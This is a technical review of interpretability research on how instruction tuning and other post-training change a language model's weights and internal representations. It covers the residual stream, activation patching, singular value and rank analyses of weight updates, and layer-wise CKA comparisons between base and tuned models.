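# How instruction tuning changes the internal processing of language models

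## Instruction tuning and how to compare a model before and after it

Instruction tuning turns a language model that continues text into one that answers requests. Developers first train a base model on a vast body of ordinary text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They then train it further on example requests paired with good responses. Asked "What is the capital of France?", a base model may simply go on to ask about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since a question can naturally be followed by a list of others, as Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A tuned model answers that the capital is Paris.

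Lambert prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI tuned from the same base, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Both models produced the right name, so in this example the tuning mainly changed what came after it. Outputs alone cannot show whether such a change comes from new mechanisms or from a different use of mechanisms that the model had already learned in pretraining.

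### From a prompt to the next token

Both models are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and both process the question in the same steps. The model splits the text into tokens, here roughly one per word and one for the question mark, and looks up a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that many of these studies use). A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It adds to it. The running total is the residual stream, a picture of the transformer that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, adopt from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. If x is the vector at one position, a layer makes two additions:

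x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at all earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention step consists of several attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Each head scores every position up to and including the current one, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum Σ a·x·W, where a is the weight on a position, x is the vector there, and W is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies. The positions a head copies from and the information it copies are therefore determined separately, and training can change either. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. One matrix detects patterns in the vector, a non-linear function sets how strongly each pattern counts, and a second matrix adds a corresponding vector to the stream. For the France question, heads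 might copy information about "capital" and "France" to the final position while MLPs add the association with Paris, though a real model spreads this work over many components.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a final matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A token with logit z gets probability exp(z) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

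The stream is a sum, so each logit is also a sum, with one term per head and per MLP, ignoring a rescaling step. A researcher can therefore calculate how much a given head adds directly to the logit for "Paris". The stream is also the only channel between components across layers and positions, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. So if tuning changes a head or an MLP, the change can affect the rest of the model only through what that component writes to the stream.

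### The stages of post-training

Few developers stop after training on example requests. Lambert divides post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is instruction tuning in the strict sense, keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but applies it only to the response tokens, so the model learns to produce answers and not to predict users' questions. In preference training, people or another model judge which of two whole responses is better, and training makes the better one more likely. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model to predict those judgments and then optimises the language model against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the pairs directly, without a reward model. The third method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards,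 has the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and reinforces the attempts that succeed.

Tülu 3 used about a million examples for SFT, about a million preference pairs, and about ten thousand prompts for the final reinforcement learning stage. Other recipes repeat or reorder the stages, and reinforcement learning uses a growing share of the compute. Most released models with "Instruct" in their names were trained with more than SFT, so the difference between such a model and its base comes from all the stages combined.

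All the stages use the same format, a chat template that wraps each message in markers that give its role: system for standing instructions, user for the person, and assistant for the model. The prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates text until it produces the marker that closes the turn. So when a tuned model receives the France question, the final token is part of the template rather than the question mark, and the model predicts the first word of its answer from the residual stream at that position.

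### Comparing two models part by part

A base model and its tuned version have the same architecture, and tuning starts from the base model's finished weights, so every weight, head and layer in one has a counterpart in the other. By contrast, if two transformers are trained separately from scratch, there is no reason for the fifth head of layer 12 to do the same job in both. Tuning also tends to take small steps. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute, Lambert gives a peak learning rate (which sets the size of each update) of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT, thirty times lower.

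There is evidence that the base and tuned models mostly still use the same internal coordinates, although their common start does not guarantee this. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured how much a tuned model's late layers depend on its own earlier ones, then repeated the measurement after fitting the rotation that best aligned the two models' internal spaces. Across five pairs, the average barely changed, from 1.609 to 1.615 logits. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can still process their base versions' internal states from the middle layers on.

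The simplest comparison feeds both models the same text and asks how far apart their next-token predictions are. The usual measure is the KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t)),

summed over all tokens t. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the distributions agree. If P gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and Q gives each 0.5, KL(P‖Q) is about 0.37 nats; swapping P and Q gives about 0.51, so the order matters. The measure also works inside a single model. Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, uses it to track how far the prediction decodable at each layer lies from the model's final one.

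One way to compare the two models' internal states is to compare directions in them. Many properties of a text seem to correspond to a direction, a vector in the model's internal space whose strength in the residual stream tracks the property. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, find a truth direction by subtracting the average state that false statements produce from the average state that true statements produce. Doing this in both models gives two vectors, whose cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. However, a direction that separates true from false statements may not be one that the model uses in answering. Testing whether the model uses it requires intervening on the model's internal states.

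Activation patching is the standard intervention. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts and three runs. In the first run, "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and the researcher saves the internal states. In the second, "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". In the third, the researcher repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the state at one layer and one position with the saved one from the first run. If the output moves toward "Paris", that state carried enough information to change the answer. If nothing changes, the information is elsewhere or in several places. Du and colleagues do the same with pairs such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They patch every layer and position in turn and record log(P(TRUE)/P(FALSE)) each time to map where the fact affects the output.

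To patch between two models, a researcher keeps the prompt fixed and takes the saved state from the other model, as *Weight Patching* (2026) describes. Suppose the base model is given the France question and is about to produce another question. The researcher replaces its state at layer 15, final position, with the tuned model's state from the same place. If "Paris" becomes the top prediction, the tuned model's first 15 layers had already produced what the answer needed, and the base model's remaining layers could use it. Patching from base to tuned tests whether the base model's states still work in the tuned model. The two directions can give different results, and Du and colleagues run both. A coarser version, model stitching, joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other.

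Such hybrids call for caution mainly because they never occur in normal use. A patched state may be unlike anything the receiving layers normally encounter, or it may activate a pathway that is otherwise dormant. In either case, the output reflects the intervention more than the model. Zhou's *Same Targets* therefore includes checks such as patching a model's own state back into itself, which should reproduce its logits exactly and did.

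### What "shallow" could mean

Much of the interest in these comparisons goes back to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and capabilities, and that alignment only teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use when it answers people. If alignment is largely about style, they reasoned, a rather small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 chosen prompts and responses. Some researchers support the hypothesis and others, including Lambert, criticize it. Part of the dispute is over what its terms mean. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" all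 lack precise definitions.

"Shallow" is also ambiguous. It can mean that tuning alters only the last few layers and leaves the earlier processing unchanged. It can mean that tuning changes the choice of only the first few tokens of a response, perhaps the opening words of a refusal, after which the base model would have continued in much the same way. Or it can mean that a short description is enough to get the tuned behaviour out of the base model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make this last meaning precise using the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights.

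A change that takes little space to record can affect more of a model's processing than one that takes far more. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, a fixed vector added to the residual stream at an early layer takes about eight kilobytes to record, yet it alters the input to every later layer and may affect every token of the response. Retraining the last layer from scratch could take hundreds of megabytes to record, but it leaves the rest of the network unchanged. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examines how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Laubrock finds his results on how the models represent the text largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis. But in the two models with a checkpoint for each training stage, stitching traced the change in the answers to weights in the early layers, so the change was not superficial in the sense of affecting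 only the end of the processing.

### Two traps

Base models handle chat templates badly, so an experiment that uses the template for both the base and the tuned model may be measuring the base model's unfamiliarity with it. Pretraining text contains few or no chat markers, and some base models have had no chance to learn them. For example, the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes chat markers whose vectors start out random and don't change until a stage after pretraining. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found that four of six base models could barely answer multiple-choice questions correctly in chat format. This can distort any comparison made in that format, including the paper's own comparison of how often models follow a misleading hint.

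Removing the template from both models also has a drawback, since developers trained the tuned model to be used with it. In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou replayed identical responses with and without the template, and the difference between tuned and base models fell by about half without it, from 1.18 to 0.55 nats. *LLM DNA* (2025), which infers from outputs which models descend from which, recommends leaving the template out as the fairer comparison, and doing so raised its accuracy by one to three percentage points. That approach is better suited to tracing descent than to studying a tuned model as people use it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps the template for the tuned model and gives the base model plain text, with otherwise identical wording. No format is neutral between the two models, so a result that holds in several formats is more trustworthy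 than a result from one.

Released pairs also differ in many ways at once. Zhou's *Same Targets* lists data, training objective, update size and training history. Gupta and colleagues found that a wrong hint sways Meta's and the Allen Institute's tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to different degrees, so a finding about one tuned model may be specific to its training recipe. Differences in update size can also mislead. Tülu 3's last reinforcement learning stage had no measurable effect on the same test at 70 billion parameters, but it had also changed the weights 45 times less than the corresponding stage at 8 billion, so the null result reveals little about reinforcement learning in larger models. Public checkpoints from each stage help, although each stage still builds on the changes made by earlier ones. Training two models from the same base with only one difference between them gives a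 cleaner comparison, but it takes more work and usually means using smaller models and simpler tasks.

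## How much the weights change, and in what pattern

Subtracting a base model's weights from those of its tuned version gives the update, the total change that tuning made. For a single weight matrix it is

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base.

Researchers usually measure the size of the weight change ΔW by dividing its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the Frobenius norm of the base weights, W_base. At a ratio of 1%, a typical weight of 0.02 has changed by about 0.0002.

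### The size of the update

In most released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the weights differ only slightly. *Shadow-FT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures the difference as Σ|W_base − W_tuned| / (Σ|W_base| + Σ|W_tuned|). This difference averages under 2% for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.3% for Yi-6B, but the paper's four Qwen3 pairs range from 2.7% to 4.2%. Because the denominator includes both models' weights, these figures are about half of what dividing by the base weights alone would give.

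*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) reports the size of the weight change relative to the base weights, averaged over layers, for eight pairs of base and tuned models. The change ranges from 0.6% for Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 15.6% for Llama 3.2 1B, with Llama 3.1 8B at 4.5%. Older releases can fall far outside this range. The first Gemma 2B changed by 61%, while its successor changed by 4.9%. The size of the change therefore depends heavily on the training recipe, even among one developer's models.

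Tuning changed all 291 weight tensors in Llama 3.1 8B and all but two small ones of the 339 in Qwen2.5-7B. Yet the tuned weights point in almost the same direction as the base weights, with cosine similarities above 0.99 in all the layers that Wang compared. Similarity this high requires the neurons to be in the same order. When Wang shuffled the neurons in one MLP, which doesn't change what it computes, its cosine similarity with the tuned version fell from about 1 to 0.002. So tuning leaves individual neurons in their places, which supports the part-by-part comparisons in the rest of the literature. Longer training on code or mathematics changes the weights much more, and specialist versions of Qwen2.5 have cosine similarities of only 0.53 to 0.75 with their base.

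Wu and colleagues used the closeness of the two models by fine-tuning the base model on 2,000 examples and adding the resulting update to the released tuned model. This raised Qwen3-4B's average benchmark score from 68.0 to 69.4, whereas fine-tuning the tuned model directly lowered it to 65.7. An update learned in one model's weights would be unlikely to work in the other's if the two models used different internal coordinates.

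Open checkpoints let researchers measure how much each stage of post-training changes the weights. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) found that SFT accounts for nearly all of the change in OLMo 2 1B. The SFT update is 9.8% of the size of the weights, the DPO update 0.4% and the reinforcement learning update 0.3%. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, report a similar imbalance in ten other training series. SFT moved the weights by 0.6% to 29%, and the preference or reinforcement learning stages that followed moved them by at most 0.7%. But reinforcement learning can move the weights as much as SFT does. In another series, SFT and reinforcement learning each started from the same Qwen3-14B model, and each moved the weights by about 8%.

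Some of these later updates are so small that rounding obscures them. Developers usually release weights in bf16, which keeps eight significant bits, so changes smaller than the rounding step are lost. In OLMo 2 1B, 39% of the weights are identical before and after DPO, and 52% are identical before and after reinforcement learning. Altaf therefore draws no conclusion about preference training from the shape of those two updates. He also found that the OLMo 2 1B SFT model was not trained from the main released version of the base model. The cosine between the two is 0.00, compared with 0.995 for a checkpoint published on a side branch. Subtracting the main release from the SFT model would therefore give a plausible-looking but meaningless update.

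A small update can still have a large effect. Qi and colleagues report that when Xiaomi applied reinforcement learning directly to MiMo-7B-Base, the weights changed by 0.2% and the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 9.6% to 49.7%. Wang replaced all 28 layers of the tuned Qwen2.5-7B with the base model's layers, keeping only the tuned embeddings, final normalisation and output matrix. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, went from 72.9% to 74.1%. This is only weak evidence that the changes to those layers had little effect. Base models in this family do about as well as tuned ones on such tests, so the score is a poor measure of whether the hybrid still follows instructions.

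### Singular values and singular vectors

The size of an update says nothing about its pattern. To describe the pattern, most studies use the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece maps an input direction u to an output direction v. When a vector x enters the matrix, the first piece takes the amount of x that lies along u₁, multiplies it by σ₁, and outputs the result along v₁. The numbers σ are the singular values, sorted from largest to smallest, and the directions are the singular vectors. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. Tuning might increase or decrease some singular values, rotate the singular vectors, or pair existing input directions with different output directions.

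He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, found two regularities. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with its instruction-tuned version and with a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from it on long worked solutions. Nearly all the singular values had grown or shrunk by about the same factor, apart from small fluctuations among the weakest. And the input and output vectors of each matrix had rotated together, by nearly the same rotation. In symbols,

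W_tuned ≈ (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ,

where U and V hold the base model's input and output vectors, Σ its singular values, α is a single number and Q a rotation. The main departure was in the reasoning model, where the matrix that writes the attention output into the residual stream had grown more than the others.

Swapping parts between the models gave results consistent with this formula. When He and Cao gave the instruction-tuned model the base model's singular values, multiplied by a constant, its accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school math word problems) stayed at about 85%, but its accuracy on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) fell from 30.4% to 26.0%. Using singular values from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same architecture but different pretraining data, reduced every score to zero. Replacing the tuned output vectors in the attention matrices with the base model's, while keeping the tuned input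 vectors, also reduced every score to zero. When He and Cao then applied the input vectors' rotation to those output vectors, GSM8K accuracy returned to 84.5%.

He and Cao conclude that scaling works like a temperature, which sets how sharply the model concentrates its attention and its probabilities, and that the matched rotation carries the meaning learned in tuning. Their tests don't establish the conclusion about rotation. If two singular values are equal, rotating their input and output vectors through the same angle leaves the matrix unchanged. If the values are merely close, a tiny change to the matrix can rotate both sides a long way, by almost the same angle. A large weight matrix has hundreds or thousands of singular values, many of them close together, so any small update would probably produce a good deal of matched rotation, whatever the model learned from it. Resetting one side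 would ruin the matrix whether or not the rotation carries meaning, because it destroys the pairing between inputs and outputs. Qwen2.5-1.5B is too different to settle the matter by comparison. A random update of the same size as the real one would be a better test.

Qi and colleagues avoid the difficulty by keeping the base model's singular vectors fixed and writing the update in those coordinates. The update then has three parts. The first changes the strength of existing links between input and output directions, the second links existing input directions to different output directions, and the third lies outside the directions the base matrix uses. They applied this method to 29 training steps across twelve series of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

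The relative sizes of the singular values hardly changed. The cosine similarity between the lists of singular values before and after training exceeded 0.9999 at every step, even where the weights had moved by 29%. This does not contradict He and Cao, because cosine similarity ignores uniform scaling. For example, the lists (2, 1) and (4, 2) have a cosine of 1. The paper that reports these cosines also uses a measure that does register scaling, the largest shift of any singular value in a matrix as a share of the matrix's largest singular value. This shift averaged less than 0.04% for the stages after SFT but reached 8.6% for the heaviest SFT runs. Where the shift was large, it was nearly uniform, as He and Cao had reported.

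The two papers differ mainly on how much the scaling matters. When Qi and colleagues removed the scaling and kept the rest of the update, the model stayed within 4.3 points of its full score on the five mathematics benchmarks in 24 of the 25 steps that had brought a clear improvement. The exception is the DeepSeek reasoning model, one of the two that He and Cao analysed. Its score fell from 49.2% to 28.9%, and it kept looping back to reconsider, writing "Wait" an average of 172 times per answer instead of 46. Scaling seems to be important in that model but dispensable in most others, so He and Cao's account of scaling may partly reflect their choice of example.

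Even this conclusion rests on fewer than 24 informative cases. In most of the steps, the scaling part made up about 1% or less of the update's squared size, and removing it made little difference, as did removing a random part of the same size. Only two SFT runs had enough scaling to test the conclusion properly. In the reasoning model, removing the scaling part lowered performance by 20.3 points, while removing a random part of the same size lowered it by 5.0. In the other, a reasoning model built on Qwen3-8B, removing the scaling part lowered performance by 4.3 points and removing the random part lowered it by 15.2.

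A random update would also show a small share of scaling. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, only 4,096 of the nearly 17 million coordinates describe changes in strength, so a random update would put about 0.02% of its squared size there. The small share therefore does not prove that tuning tends to recombine pretrained directions. In a square matrix, the base model's singular vectors span the whole space, so every possible update, useful or not, counts as such a recombination. Finding out whether the tuned model reuses the base model's machinery in any stronger sense would require studying its circuits, which this decomposition does not identify.

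### What an unchanged rank means

The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values above zero, which is also the number of independent routes through it. Real weight matrices and updates nearly always have full rank by this definition, so researchers use softer measures that estimate how many routes carry a substantial share of the total. Two of these measures have led to opposite impressions of the same updates.

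Effective rank turns the singular values into shares, qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσ, and takes the exponential of their entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ).

Stable rank compares the total of the squared singular values with the largest one:

stable rank = Σσᵢ² / σ₁².

If a matrix has ten equal singular values, the effective rank and the stable rank are both 10. If one singular value is 5 and the other nine are 1, the shares are 5/14 for the first and 1/14 for each of the others, which gives an entropy of 2.06 and an effective rank of about 7.9. The stable rank is (25 + 9)/25, or 1.36. The matrix therefore uses most of its ten directions by effective rank, but little more than one by stable rank. Both results are correct, and they differ because the nine weak directions together add a lot to the entropy but little to the sum of squares.

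According to Altaf, *Timber* (2025), which shares some authors with *Shadow-FT*, measured the effective rank of the full weight matrices of Llama and Qwen3 models before and after post-training. The effective rank was about 85% of its maximum and almost unchanged. The paper took this as evidence from the weights that post-training is superficial.

Altaf reproduced the measurement and found that post-training changes the effective rank of the weights by 0.13% in Qwen3-0.6B and by 0.06% in Qwen3-8B. He then added random noise to the base Qwen3-0.6B, scaling it in each matrix to the size of the real update. The noise changed the effective rank by only 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, both with plain Gaussian noise and with noise that had exactly the real update's singular values along random directions. The released tuned model, which contains the real update,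 scores 64.5% in its own chat format.

Part of the drop came from answers that ran past the length limit. But of the answers that the damaged models finished, only 7% to 8% were right, against 63% for the intact base model. Although the experiment covers only one small model and one task, it is enough to show that the measure cannot establish that an update is superficial, because it barely changes even when an update wrecks the model. The experiment does not show that post-training is deep either. Across seven pairs, random noise of equal size changed the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real update did, so the real update has some structure that noise lacks.

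*Timber* also proposed improving tuned models by keeping the strongest directions of the update, as many as its effective rank, and shrinking the others to a fifth of their size. In Qwen3-0.6B, this shrinking affects about 1% of the update's squared size. Altaf found that it had no effect on GSM8K accuracy, which stayed at 62.3%, while shrinking the whole update by about a quarter raised accuracy to 65.8%. On GPQA, *Timber* had reported a gain of about five points for this model, but Altaf measured a gain of 0.9, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to +4.0. His setup was not identical to *Timber*'s, and he tested the model only with extended reasoning turned off.

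### Does alignment leave its own mark?

An update's rank is easier to interpret beside the rank of pure noise, so Altaf used the difference between two random initialisations of the same model as a baseline. He compared the updates from several training runs of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The SFT run used 10,000 instruction examples. Three control runs used the same optimiser settings and number of tokens, but trained on Wikipedia articles, Python code, or Wikipedia articles with the words scrambled. The table gives the two ranks as fractions of their maximum, and the strongest direction's share of the total squared singular values.

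| Matrix | Effective rank | Stable rank | Share of strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT update | 0.816 | 0.097 | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia update | 0.810 | 0.093 | 4.0% |
| Python code update | 0.817 | 0.094 | 3.8% |
| Scrambled text update | 0.745 | 0.042 | 9.0% |
| DPO update | 0.810 | 0.053 | 5.8% |
| DPO update, half the labels swapped | 0.811 | 0.055 | 5.7% |
| Random noise | 0.928 | 0.436 | 0.6% |

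The SFT update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, as in the example with ten singular values. Unlike in that example, the tail holds most of the squared size. The update's effective rank is 12% below that of noise, which could suggest that the update is diffuse, but its stable rank is lower by a factor of 4.5.

These patterns are not specific to instruction tuning. The SFT, Wikipedia and code updates are nearly identical on both measures. In a second model, SmolLM2-360M, the training data did affect the stable rank, but SFT fell between Wikipedia and code. In both models, the most concentrated update came from scrambled text, from which a model can learn little beyond word frequencies. Altaf tested whether this happens because the update mainly pushes the model toward common words, but found the same tendency in other runs, so the result remains unexplained.

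The control for preference training was closer still. One DPO run used 10,000 pairs of better and worse responses. The other used the same pairs with the labels swapped in a random half, which left no net preference to learn. On new pairs, the normally trained model preferred the better response 65% of the time and the control 51%, about chance. Yet the two weight updates had the same size and almost the same shape.

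These controls show that a concentrated update is not a sign of alignment, so a few dominant directions in an update do not prove that alignment must be a small, targeted change. SFT and training on Wikipedia still moved the weights in different directions, which singular values do not measure. The updates from two SFT runs with different random seeds had a cosine of 0.19, against 0.006 between SFT and Wikipedia. Two normal DPO runs had a cosine of 0.084, while the second of them had a cosine of 0.001 with the run on swapped labels. Some of the agreement may come from shared examples, since the runs in each SFT or DPO pair had 16% to 19% of their data in common. But two Wikipedia runs that shared only 1% of their data still had a cosine of 0.08. What the model learned seems to affect the directions of the update but hardly their number. Altaf's own training runs used models of half a billion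 parameters or less, but he found the same mixture of strong directions and a long tail in all thirteen released pairs he measured, up to 8 billion parameters.

### The matrix that produces the logits

Those measurements leave out the final matrix, which produces the logits. If tuning mainly changed which words a model prefers, this matrix would be a natural place to look for the change. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) decomposed it in the base and tuned versions of two models. Each singular vector on the vocabulary side assigns a number to every token, so he could list the twenty highest-scoring tokens for each of the thirty strongest vectors.

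In Gemma-2-2B, each vector's list of top tokens was the same before and after tuning, and a score for the similarity among those tokens' rows changed by less than 0.003 for every vector. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several vectors whose top tokens had all been brackets and punctuation came to favour words in Turkish, Korean and English. Miyashita concludes that post-training rebuilt this layer in Qwen and left it unchanged in Gemma.

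The contrast between Qwen and Gemma may be partly an effect of the method. Qwen's first singular value is 135, and the next nineteen lie close together, between 23 and 14. When values are this close, a small change in the matrix can mix their vectors, as with the rotations that He and Cao measured, and a list of top tokens could then look entirely new although the matrix had barely changed. Gemma's largest values are further apart, at 410, 107 and below, which makes its leading vectors harder to disturb. Comparing the whole space spanned by the thirty vectors, instead of one vector at a time, would show how much of Qwen's restructuring is real. Gemma's result is easier to interpret: if the final matrix promotes the same groups of tokens as before, the tuned model's different answers must come mostly from changes earlier in the network, which alter the states that reach the matrix.

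## Which layers represent text differently after tuning

Researchers run the same text through the base and tuned models and compare the residual streams layer by layer to find where the models' internal states begin to differ. They can't rely on the size of the weight changes, because later layers can amplify or cancel a small change made earlier.

### Measuring the difference at one layer

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) averages the vectors over all the tokens of a text to get one vector per text at each layer of each model. It then compares the base and tuned models with three measures. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two models' vectors for each text. The mean shift, ‖μ_tuned − μ_base‖, is the distance between the two models' average vectors over all texts. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities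 among the texts in the base model with the pattern in the tuned model. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for comparing neural networks.

To calculate CKA, stack the base model's vectors into a matrix X with one row per text, and subtract the average row from every row. Do the same with the tuned model's vectors to get Y. The products K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ are tables in which each entry is the dot product of two texts' vectors within one model. Then

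CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

summed over all pairs of texts. This is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if the two models' vectors are uncorrelated across the texts.

CKA stays the same when the whole space is rotated or uniformly scaled. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this because networks trained from different random starts have no common axes. They did not want a measure that also stays the same when individual directions are stretched, because such a measure cannot tell representations apart once the vectors have as many dimensions as there are texts. A base model and its tuned version mostly share their axes, so a rotation between them is a real change that CKA misses. CKA also subtracts the average, so if tuning added the same vector to every state at some layer, CKA would stay at 1 even though every later layer received a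 different input. Cosine similarity and the mean shift would both detect this change.

Two networks can also have a high CKA despite representing text differently. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) shows that when one direction carries nearly all the variance, CKA reduces to how well the two networks agree on that direction. It also shows that a handful of unusual inputs can produce such a direction. Suppose the variance along one direction is seven times the variance along a second. If two networks agree perfectly on the first direction and not at all on the second, their CKA is 49/50, or 0.98.

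Low values can be misleading too. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) uses CKA between a layer's input and output to choose which layers to train, and it found a value near zero for the first layer of RoBERTa, a text-encoding model. The method reads the state at a marker that opens every text. Before the first layer, that state is identical for all texts, so when CKA subtracts the average, nothing is left to compare. Including the layer rather than leaving it out changed test scores by less than 0.2 points on average. Reading the state at the final token of a chat template would cause the same problem at the input to the first layer.

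### The last layers diverge most

Zhao and colleagues compared base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They chose these families because both have a version trained with SFT alone. They used texts from seven test sets covering knowledge questions, mathematics, encyclopedia articles, code, instructions, conversation and toxic language.

In the 64-layer, 32-billion-parameter model, CKA stays above 0.98 until about layer 56 and then falls to about 0.94 by the final layer. The mean shift stays below 1 in most layers and jumps to over 12 in the last five. The paper places this jump after layer 35 of 40, but 40 layers is the depth of the 13-billion-parameter model. Cosine similarity also falls near the final layer.

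The divergence is modest. A CKA of 0.94 means the final layers of the two models still arrange texts in much the same way. The mean shift has no fixed scale, so it can increase because the states grow, and they grow much larger over the last fifth of the layers in both base and tuned models. The effective rank of the states also drops sharply in those layers, so a few strong directions dominate both the states and the CKA. But cosine similarity ignores length, so growth alone cannot explain the late divergence.

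The 1-billion-parameter comparison may not be valid. Zhao and colleagues list the main release of OLMo 2 1B as their base model, but Altaf found that the SFT version was trained from a different checkpoint.

Even in the larger models, late divergence may originate in earlier layers. The state at layer 60 also contains any changes the previous 59 layers made, along with the effects of those changes on the layers that followed. Zhao and colleagues ran three further tests to find the cause.

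They first measured how far the weights moved, but only in the attention matrices and in a separate fine-tuning run on another dataset. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers and rose after the midpoint to more than 0.10 in the last. Across layers, this change correlated at −0.79 with the cosine similarity between the base and SFT models. Both quantities drift with depth, so a strong correlation is unsurprising and is weak evidence of causation. The paper suggests that the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens as it passes back through the layers. But the residual stream connects every layer directly to the output, and common optimisers rescale each weight's gradient, so a weaker signal does not necessarily produce a smaller weight update.

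In a second test, Zhao and colleagues used the state at each layer to predict the next token directly. In the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MMLU text stayed below 5% for the first 50 layers, rose to over 60% within the last 14, and fell to 52% at the final layer. They interpret the rise as the emergence of task adaptation. It could equally reflect how any transformer, tuned or not, gradually converts its states into a form that the output matrix can turn into a prediction.

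The third test swapped blocks of layers between the base and SFT models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, replacing layers in the first fifth of the base model with SFT layers lowered the MMLU score by 0.001, and replacing layers in the last fifth lowered it by 0.002. Replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. The paper reports a similar pattern in other models and test sets, but the gain is small, equal to three more correct answers per thousand questions. As with Wang's layer swap in Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU scores are also weak evidence of which layers make a model follow instructions.

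### Where training is most useful

Zhao and colleagues found that the last layers are not the best ones to train, even if they change most. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Standard LoRA adds these matrices to every layer. Zhao and colleagues instead divided each model into five equal segments of layers and concentrated the trainable parameters in some segments, keeping the total roughly constant.

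In OLMo 2 7B, training a single segment gave 37.5% on GSM8K, against 28% for standard LoRA. The paper calls this segment "upper-middle", but the segment's code, 01000, marks the second fifth of the layers from the input, or roughly layers 7 to 13 of 32. The best settings in the larger models also used middle segments, but improved less on standard LoRA, from 27% to 30% at 13 billion parameters and from 29% to 32% at 32 billion. Training only the first fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model gave 22%. Training only the last fifth of the 1-billion-parameter model gave 13.5%, against 19% for standard LoRA.

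The same pattern appeared on ToxiGen, which tests how well models recognise toxic language. Zhao and colleagues divided the 13-billion-parameter model into ten segments, and accuracy rose from 45.0% for the first segment to 47.7% for the fifth, then fell to 38.2% for the last.

A possible explanation for these results is that the largest changes and the useful changes occur in different layers. A change in the middle layers can alter what the model computes, and later layers can build on it. The last few layers are mostly limited to using what the model has already computed. The large differences near the output may therefore result from useful changes in earlier layers.

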